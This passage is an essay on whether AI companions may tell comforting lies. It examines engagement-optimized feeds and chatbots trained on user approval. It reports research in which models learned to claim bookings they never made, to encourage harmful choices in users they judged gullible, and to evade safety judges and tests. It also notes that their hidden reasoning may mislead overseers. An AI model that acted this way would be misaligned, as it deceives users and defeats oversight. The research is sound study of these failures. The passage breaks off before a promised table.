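Suppose each white lie has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being discovered. A friend who tells one a day would be caught about once in 27 years, while an AI that tells one a day in each of a million homes would be caught about 100 times a day. When a friend is caught, one friendship suffers, but the news that a household AI invents telephone calls would reach everyone who owns one.

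Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues make a similar argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its AI model Claude to behave. They write that because Claude talks to so many people, dishonesty that seems right in a single conversation can still badly damage trust in what it tells people later.

Suppose the old man knows that the AI invents some of the calls it reports from his son, and the son has started ringing again, on 5 days out of every 100. The AI reports those calls and invents one on 19 of the other 95 days. The old man is told of 24 calls, of which 5 happened, so he should give each report a 5 in 24 chance of being true, or about 21 percent. If he takes comfort in proportion to that chance, the 24 doubtful reports comfort him exactly as much as 5 certain ones would have. Inventing more calls never raises the total, and it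 leaves him unsure of the real ones. The lies add comfort only if he doesn't know about them, or if a faint hope cheers him more than the odds justify, as it does some people.

*Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) reports an experiment on external human-machine interfaces (EHMIs), the displays that automated vehicles use to signal to people outside them. The researchers warned one group of participants, but not the other, that the interface might deceive them. After each encounter, participants rated their trust from 0 to 10. The warned group trusted the interface significantly less, whether its signal had been honest or deceptive. The researchers' model also showed that deception for everyone's benefit can be worthwhile under certain conditions. They call the evidence on long-term trust preliminary, and people may trust a car's display differently from an AI companion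 they talk to every evening.

These considerations count against a general license to lie. A defender could still propose narrower permissions, and three are worth testing on the invented call.

### If he agreed beforehand

On its first day in the flat, the AI could ask the old man whether it may sometimes tell him comforting things that aren't true. If he says yes, it seems to deceive him only in a way he has chosen. But the arithmetic above still applies, because he knows about the policy. When the AI tells him that his son rang, he will wonder whether it is only saying so to comfort him. The lies will work only once he has forgotten that he allowed them, and by then he may be making decisions about his will that he didn't foresee when he agreed.

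Advance agreement works much better when the falsehood doesn't need to fool anyone. A man can play cards against an AI that bluffs, or ask it to pretend to be his son for ten minutes so that he can practice an apology, and he knows throughout what the AI is doing.

Advance consent can also work for dementia. A woman with a recent diagnosis might write down that, once she no longer remembers her husband's death, her carers may tell her he is at work. The agreement still holds after she forgets, because she made it with the forgetting in mind. It would cover only the lies she foresaw, so a carer who wanted to tell her something else would need another justification.

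### If he would approve on finding out

The lunch club plans a surprise party for the old man's 75th birthday, and the AI tells him that the minibus is taking him to an eye test. Most people would quickly forgive this lie. He would be unlikely to forgive the AI for inventing the call from his son, because he would learn that he had been happy for weeks about something that never happened.

So this permission separates the two cases correctly, but the AI would have to predict his approval, and it has an incentive to tell the lie. Suppose it considers 1,000 possible lies, of which he would approve 50, and its predictions are right 95 percent of the time. It will correctly approve about 47 of the 50 and wrongly approve about 47 of the other 950, so he would resent about half of the lies it told. The AI could also manipulate him into approving, as it could with the tests of later endorsement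 for changed desires.

One remedy is to make the approval real by requiring the AI to confess. Psychologists who deceive volunteers in an experiment are normally expected to explain the deception afterward. If the AI had to confess every lie within a week, it could still send him to the party, but it would have little reason to invent the call, because the confession would reduce his happiness more than the lie had raised it.

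### If the lie is trivial

An old man burns his soup and asks the AI how it smells. Saying "lovely" seems harmless, and Schweitzer's advice, as Advisory Board reports it, would mostly allow it. Schweitzer considers a well-meant lie better than a cruel truth when the lie has no long-term consequences, and he accepts less-than-honest reassurance when someone wants reassurance more than facts. He also recommends asking people what they would prefer.

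The permission clearly excludes the invented call, but small lies add up. An AI that tells 30 a day tells nearly 11,000 a year, and a man who is told that every soup he makes is lovely will eventually serve a burnt one to the lunch club. The AI's praise would also come to mean nothing to him, even when his soup was good. The AI also can't always know in advance whether a lie that seems trivial to it will matter to him.

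White lies also serve the people who tell them. *The Ways We Lie* lists avoiding embarrassment and winning affection among the usual motives. The household AI has no embarrassment to avoid, but "lovely" may earn a better evening rating than "a bit burnt", so the company also gains from the lie.

Allowing the AI to tell small lies, such as lies about soup, does little harm but also little good. The lies that would make the old man's evenings much happier are about his son, his friends and his health, and those are riskier. In most small cases the AI can say something tactful and true instead. *Ethical Deception*, a forum post about AI assistants, distinguishes white lies from tactful omission, which means holding back something hurtful while staying respectful. The AI needn't announce every night that the son hasn't rung. If the old man asks whether he has, the AI can say no and offer to help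 him write to his son.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to tell white lies. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that many people think it fine to say you love a gift you dislike, but they want Claude to hold a higher standard. They want honesty to work almost like a hard constraint, their term for an absolute prohibition, though it isn't one. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi approves, writing that on honesty "you have to go all the way".

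OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes an example similar to the old man's. A user has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model should say that it can't predict her response and offer to talk about rebuilding trust. It shouldn't say it's sure she will forgive him, because that would be a lie told to calm him.

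OpenAI has updated the document since that October 2025 version, in December 2025 and August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rule on white lies either time. The August changes include guidance on handling users' false premises and a new section on being clear about what a model can and can't do.

The two companies differ more over who can authorize a falsehood.

| Case | Anthropic | OpenAI |
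|---|---|---|
| A kind lie nobody asked for | No | No |
| A falsehood the user asks for, as in role play | Yes, because both sides know it isn't sincere | Yes, on an explicit instruction |
| A falsehood that the business running the product orders | A persona with another name is fine, but false information that could deceive the user is not | The model should generally comply, though the business may be breaking OpenAI's usage policies |
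| Leaving something out | Often fine, unless it creates a false impression | Counts as a lie if it would materially change the user's understanding |

The third row matters most to the old man. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override. The business that builds the product can give those instructions, so the company behind the household AI could order a lie the old man never agreed to. A different rule might still block the invented call. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec on respecting real-world ties, which discourages anything that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. The section has the document's highest authority level, so a business can't switch it off.

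Askell and colleagues define deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. This definition alone would let the AI lie about the surprise party. But Claude is also supposed to sincerely assert only what it believes, so it would have to get him onto the minibus without lying. Claude has more freedom in how it comforts people. When someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently, Claude shouldn't simply say no. It can say that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were and that the grief reflects how much they cared.

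Few researchers have directly studied whether people want comforting lies from machines. Evidence from human conversation is mixed. Santa Clara University's *White Lies* notes that people lie a great deal but mostly don't want others to deceive them. Companies market emotional support chatbots such as Replika and Character.ai as help with stress and wellbeing. In *Sweet Little Lies*, Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026) have begun to study whether users end up worse off when these chatbots lie.

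Neither company claims that its models always follow these rules. OpenAI says its document is partly a target and admits that training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it. Training on users' approval is an obvious way for this to happen. In one experiment, a chatbot trained this way learned to report bookings it had not made.

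## Feeds that optimize for engagement

Companies already run systems that measure people's responses and use them to decide what to show next, though nobody has built the daughter's AI. A recommender system is a program that picks which posts or videos each user sees. On most large social networks it optimizes engagement, meaning clicks, likes, shares and time spent. Suppose the daughter gives the old man a tablet with a video app for the evenings when nobody phones.

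### How a feed chooses

Each time he opens the app, the recommender goes through roughly these steps.

1. It gathers some hundreds of candidate videos, from accounts he follows and from others that similar viewers watched.
2. It predicts how he would respond to each one: the chance that he likes it, the minutes he would watch, the chance that he shares it.
3. It multiplies each prediction by a weight that engineers have chosen, and adds up the results.
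4. It sorts the videos by score and plays the top one.
5. It records what he does, and the next round of training adjusts its predictions to match.

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). In the code that Twitter published that spring, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

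Here is an invented case, with weights of 1 for a like, 0.5 for each minute and 10 for a share.

| Video | Chance of a like | Minutes watched | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger screams at a bus driver | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.06 | 2.15 |
| Restoring a 1960s bus | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 1.25 |
| A new card game for two | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The feed plays the video of a quarrel first, although it is the one the viewer is least likely to like. If he watches to the end, the system will predict longer viewing times for other videos of quarrels. The video of a card game is further down, and if he never scrolls that far, the system gets no data on how he would have responded to it.

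Engineers set the weights largely by A/B tests, in which they show different versions of the feed to different users and keep the version that does better, often on time spent or return visits. In Twitter's tests, people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a plain list of the newest tweets from accounts they followed. So this tuning tends to push the system in the same direction as its training.

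A typical recommender is a weak maximizer. It ranks the next few items well but doesn't usually plan months ahead, and it can affect the old man only by choosing his next video.

### Why longer sessions can leave people worse off

People can spend a long time on a feed without wanting to, although a company could defend time spent as a proxy for happiness by saying that people stay where they enjoy themselves. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips without thinking about it. A kind host who concludes that he loves chips will refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that somebody takes it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host would probably be right to conclude that he loves salad.

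In their model, a user consumes items one after another, and two parts of him decide whether to go on. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of him. "System 2" looks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as what he really wants. Four numbers describe his situation:

- *v*, the average value of an item to System 2 while he is still interested;
- *W*, what he gives up with each item by not doing something else;
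- *q*, the chance after each item that he still wants more;
- *p*, the chance that an item hooks System 1, so that he takes the next one whether he wants it or not. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. At first he is interested, and gains *v* − *W* on each item. Then he has had enough, but he can't leave until an item fails to hook him, and he loses *W* on each one in the meantime. On average, then:

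items per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, System 2 doesn't open the app at all. Let *W* = 1 and *v* = 2.

| What the platform serves | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its original mix | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Videos that stay interesting for longer | 0.947 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
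| Videos that are harder to stop watching | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Videos that are harder still to stop watching | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can observe how long a session lasts but not how much the user benefits, and the middle two rows have the same session length. An engineer who raised *p* a little at a time would see sessions lengthen steadily until the user abruptly quit for good. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero.

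The company in this model wants its users to be happy but mistakes what they do for what they want, so removing the advertising would not solve the problem. Moreishness can also help users. If gripping videos are also somewhat better, so that *v* rises from 2 toward 2.4 as *p* rises from 0 toward 1, the benefit rises from 10 to 11 at *p* = 0.5 before it falls.

The model assumes that the user knows his own weakness and avoids any app that would do him more harm than good. Someone who underestimates how hard it will be to stop can end up worse off than if he had never started. The model also assumes that the user's tastes stay the same however many videos he watches.

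Before the work on changing rewards, Carroll had explored that possibility with other colleagues in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. A recommender that pursued only engagement scored 7.49 by its users' preferences at the time, −0.08 by their initial preferences, and −1.09 by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. A recommender penalized for shifting preferences scored about 30 percent lower on the first measure (5.28) but much higher on the other two (6.21 and 4.57). The researchers also wrote the rules by which the users changed, so the result shows that a recommender can gain by shifting people's tastes, but not how much real feeds do this.

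### What users say about their feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users to compare engagement with stated preferences. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. The table gives the difference between the ratings of the two lists in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the ratings vary. Researchers commonly call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

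| What participants rated | Algorithm's picks compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| The reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| The reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| The reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see more tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see more tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

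Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices and came away a little happier as well as angrier. But the political tweets it selected were angrier than the ones readers would have seen anyway, and readers wanted them less. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the algorithm merely gives people what they would have chosen.

The audit sampled each feed on at most a few days. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a survey isn't much like scrolling. Its results also don't show whether the effects last.

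### Paying people to stop

The economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues tested the value of social media more directly, by offering Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the American elections of November 2018. They compared these users with a randomly chosen group that stayed on. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day. They knew less about the news, their political views were less polarized, and their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations on an index of survey answers. After the payments stopped, they still used Facebook over a fifth less than the comparison group.

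In a later experiment, published in 2022, Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song looked for the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues had put into their model. Some of the roughly 2,000 participants were paid to use social media less for three weeks, and they still used it less after the payments ended, which suggests a habit. Others got an app that let them limit their own future use, and their use fell by about 16 percent even though nobody paid them to set limits. A person with no System 1 would have no reason to set them. The researchers estimated that lapses of self-control account for 31 percent of social media use. They also found that people only partly foresee these lapses, so the model somewhat overstates users' self-awareness.

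The largest experiment of this kind found smaller benefits. In 2020 Allcott and colleagues, working with Meta, paid about 35,000 people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram. Those who stayed off for six weeks reported better moods than those who stayed off for one, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move someone from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd.

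Those numbers are the main evidence that average harms are small, and other research points the same way. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their wellbeing. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment from the 2020 election that changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on hostility between the parties up to three months later. But in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported that changing how much hostile partisan content 1,256 X users saw for ten days shifted their feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

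A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few people. An experiment would show an average gain of 0.05 standard deviations if everyone felt very slightly better after leaving, but also if one person in twenty gained a full standard deviation and the rest gained nothing. Most of these experiments studied adults, while the lawsuits concern children. Someone who leaves Facebook also still lives among people who use it, so no such experiment can measure what would happen if everybody's feed changed, or if authors stopped writing for the algorithm. The evidence supports modest average harm and real trouble with self-control, but not the claim that feeds make most users miserable.

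### The courts

Two American juries ruled against social media companies within a day of each other in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google, which owns YouTube, was a substantial factor in the harm, and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In New Mexico, the jury found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, a total of $375 million (ConsumerAffairs, *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*).

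In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 makes it hard to sue a platform over what its users post, so the Los Angeles lawyers challenged design features such as autoplay and endless scroll. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and both companies have appealed. Meta says that teenage mental health can't be linked to a single app. The jury had to decide what contributed to one woman's illness, which is a different question from the average effect that an experiment estimates.

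New Mexico's case went on to a second phase without a jury. In August the judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. He also ordered monthly limits on teenagers' use, as Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports. But according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech as reasons he couldn't order changes to the algorithm, autoplay or infinite scroll. Meta said it would appeal.

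Later that month Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle with a large group of states, subject to a federal judge's approval. Under the terms reported in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. These users can also choose a feed that isn't personalized by an algorithm. The defaults matter because teenagers may not turn on optional limits themselves. According to an internal document from the trial, described in National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*, 1.8 percent of teenagers used Instagram's optional "Take a Break" feature.

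No second jury in Los Angeles has reached a verdict yet. The next trial there was to hear two teenagers' claims, but Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on November 2 (*Snapchat settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuits over alleged addictive Snapchat design* puts the next test cases in March 2027.

### Europe and the "not interested" button

The European Commission has come closer to regulating the ranking itself. Its Digital Services Act lets it fine a large platform up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover for failing to deal with risks its service creates. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's design breached the act. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the Commission was concerned that the endless supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode",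 a fair description of System 1. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook. According to Eunews (2026), a spokesman said in September that the Commission had received no satisfactory offer that would let it close the cases, and that it was working on a proposal for a social media ban.

On November 6 the Commission found, again provisionally, that pressing "not interested" on TikTok may not change what a user sees, because the recommender gives watch time priority over the user's stated wish. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences and stop using watch time as a criterion. TikTok disputes the findings and can respond before any final decision.

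People rarely choose an alternative feed when a platform offers one. According to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), an official said that only 0.2 percent of TikTok's users choose the non-personalized feed that the act already requires. This could mean that people like the algorithm, as TikTok might argue, but it could equally mean that most people never open the settings, or that a feed with no personalization is a poor substitute for one that respects what they ask for.

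### How close this comes to wireheading

Time spent and return visits, like the rats' lever presses, measure wanting better than liking. Popular accounts sometimes present the feed as an early form of the dopamine drip, but a wireheaded person is content. Feeds don't aim at contentment, and the experiments suggest that on average they leave people slightly less content than they would be without them.

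Feeds are good evidence about what can happen when a proxy is optimized. Companies with skilled engineers, enormous amounts of data and years of practice optimized a reasonable-looking measure, and on political tweets at least, it diverged from what users said they wanted. This happened without superhuman intelligence. Feeds are much weaker evidence about what a machine would do if it really maximized happiness, because none of them has been optimized for happiness.

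The difference between a feed and an AI that rewrites desires matters most for detecting a failure. People who regret their evenings on an app complain about it, set limits, tell researchers they didn't want the angry tweets they were shown, and sometimes sue. This evidence against feeds depends on users who can still tell what they wanted from what they got. If an AI had rewritten a person's desires to match what it provided, that person would not complain or set limits, and would report being happy in surveys.

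A feed that optimized for users' own reports would be a closer parallel to a happiness-maximizing AI. Milli and colleagues simulated one by re-ranking about twenty tweets for each person by which ones they said they wanted to see. The resulting selection was happier and less angry than the algorithm's. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side, including criticism of the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed. So even this mild attempt to please people worked partly by removing what they would rather not hear, and it could only choose among tweets that somebody had already written.

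## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A chatbot writes each reply for the person who asked, so it has many more ways to please them than a feed does. If the old man asks the household AI whether to write to his son or wait for an apology, it can tell him that he has every right to wait, since it was his son who stopped calling. Or it can point out that, by his own account, both of them said harsh things, and offer to help him write a short letter.

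Suppose the company trains the AI on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of each reply. As with the evening ratings, training favors whatever pleases users soonest. If 70 men in 100 approve when the AI takes their side and 50 approve when it suggests the letter, it will take their side more and more often, even if the letters would have ended some of the quarrels by summer.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as unjustified agreement or endorsement and distinguishes it from empathy. The AI can tell the old man that two years of silence must hurt without agreeing that his son is to blame. But if a reply does both, a thumbs-up doesn't show which one he liked, so training on it rewards both. Companies use such ratings because they are cheap and immediate. They rarely find out whether a conversation helped with the problem that prompted it.

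Training a chatbot to be friendly can cause the same problem, even without user ratings. Cherwell's *Oxford study warns ‘friendly’ AI chatbots are more likely to mislead users* (2026), an article in a student newspaper, describes research in which Lujain Ibrahim, Luc Rocher and their team trained five models to be warmer and more empathetic. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and agreed more readily with users who were wrong.

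### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

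An invented example shows how this can happen. The main signal scores a flattering reply 0.4 and an honest one 0.6, while the thumbs-up signal scores them 0.9 and 0.6. The thumbs-up signal makes up 10 percent of the total reward before the update, and three changes each add 12 percentage points to its share.

| Changes made | Share of the thumbs-up signal | Reward for flattery | Reward for honesty |
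|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Any one | 22% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Any two | 34% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| All three | 46% | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would see honesty win every time.

OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec told models to avoid it, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

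The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. It measured thumbs-ups, users' preferences between two replies, and how much people used the model. An update that taught the model to win thumbs-ups would probably win them in the test too. The testers were the only people in the process who judged the replies by another standard.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own data that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a release even when the metrics look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy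 post mortem*, was glad the company had explained itself but thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

This is a company's account of its own mistake, and OpenAI says only that the thumbs-up signal "likely" amplified the problem. It describes no experiment that removed the changes one by one, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The episode is stronger evidence that testing can miss sycophancy, because a company with hundreds of millions of users released a plainly sycophantic model after its usual checks had come out well. People noticed within days, perhaps because the change was abrupt. If the model had changed as much over a year, fewer of them would have remembered how it used to talk.

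Complaints aren't a reliable guide either. Anderson and colleagues point out that users objected when ChatGPT became too flattering and again when it became cold.

### Invented bookings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already tried a more extreme version of this training in four settings, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model to write more like it had in its best-rated conversations and less like it had in its worst-rated ones, then sent it back to the users.

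| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What wins approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | A strong temptation, such as drug use | Support for giving in | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking help | A request for a ticket, which the booking software can't complete | Not hearing about the error | To claim that it had made the booking, or to discourage the trip |
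| Advice on a decision | Doubts about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks and push the user toward it |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

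In the booking setting, the user couldn't see whether the software had worked. Users tended to give the model a bad rating when it admitted an error, so it learned to hide errors. Sometimes it reported a booking that didn't exist, sometimes it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and sometimes it kept asking for travel details. The household AI's invented call from the son works the same way, because the old man can't easily check the telephone company's records.

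Few real users would reward a chatbot therapist for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues also tried a mixed population. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. The researchers described this minority to the model as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their bad ideas while giving everyone else good advice. It still learned this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

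Some invented approval rates show why targeting exploitable users increases approval. Suppose good advice wins approval from 70 percent of ordinary users and 40 percent of exploitable ones, while encouragement wins it from 5 percent of ordinary users and 90 percent of exploitable ones.

| Policy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 69.4% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 6.7% |
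| Encouragement for the exploitable 2%, good advice for the rest | 70.4% |

Targeting gains one percentage point, and if only approval counts, nothing offsets that gain. Averages also make the harm hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2 percent exploitable users scored about the same as the original. The researchers assumed the 2 percent figure and did not estimate how many real people are exploitable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If 2 percent of them were exploitable, that would be 10 million people.

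Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. The first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The second used another language model to judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and instead talked users out of their trips, which the judge was less likely to catch.

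The researchers also let the trained model write out its reasoning where users couldn't see it. The model nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user's wellbeing, and it quite often justified deceiving users the same way. Williams and colleagues warn that this written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply. If it doesn't, a developer checking it for bad intentions could be misled by the mostly good ones written there.

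The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The results show what training does with exploitable feedback, but not how much real feedback is exploitable. Williams and colleagues call their setup for advice on decisions unrealistic, but they cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on feedback from real people learned to mislead those people about whether the models' answers were correct. They also note that nobody knows how much of the flattery in ordinary chatbots comes from training on feedback and how much comes from the text the models had already learned from.

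### Advice that people rate highly

OpenAI withdrew an extreme case, but milder sycophancy was common in the chatbots that stayed on the market. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On general requests for advice and other prompts, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases.

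The Decoder describes a milder case. Someone had left their trash hanging on a tree in a park with no bins and asked whether that was all right. The top-voted reply on Reddit said that when a park has no bins, visitors are expected to take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse what the participants had done or to challenge it.

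| Difference after the sycophantic reply | Imagined quarrels | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and said they were more likely to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a sycophantic one. Making the reply sound less human did not change these judgments. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less, but the reply changed their views of the quarrel just as much.

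A company that trained on these ratings would make its chatbot more sycophantic, and the old man would be less likely to write his letter. However, every reply in the experiments either endorsed participants or disapproved of them, because when the researchers tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval. The difference could therefore come partly from criticism making people more willing to apologize. In the real conflicts, some participants may also have been right. The experiments also measured what people intended just after reading a reply, which may differ from what they later did.

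In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants chose how to donate money after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations didn't differ between the three groups. This is reassuring about AI's power to sway people, though it's also what we would expect if the chatbots agreed with whatever people already meant to do. In another experiment, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI gave bad reasons.

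Outside the laboratory, people say they often act on this advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95 percent came back two to three weeks later. By then, 75 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60 percent of those who discussed a hobby. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60 percent said they followed it.

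People who discussed a problem got no measurable benefit compared with a control group who talked about hobbies. Right after the conversation, they felt slightly worse than the control group, by about 0.09 on the researchers' wellbeing scale, but the gap had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so people who act on suggestions may just have been doing better anyway.

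Some of the results favor the chatbot. Reviewers judged only 0.09 percent of its messages potentially harmful, and a filter stopped those from reaching anyone. Giving it personal details about the user made people slightly more likely to follow its advice (78 percent, compared with 74) and left them slightly better off at the follow-up than people who got impersonal advice. But everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether a conversation is better than none. It is also weak evidence about people who talk to an AI every night, because it tested only one conversation.

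### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest of these randomized trials. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

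The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote, to control how friendly the chatbot was. Adding the vector made the chatbot joke, confide in people, and claim feelings and experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. They built five versions and assigned participants to them at random. The table compares the friendly versions with the distant ones. All scales run from 0 to 100 except the two measures of health.

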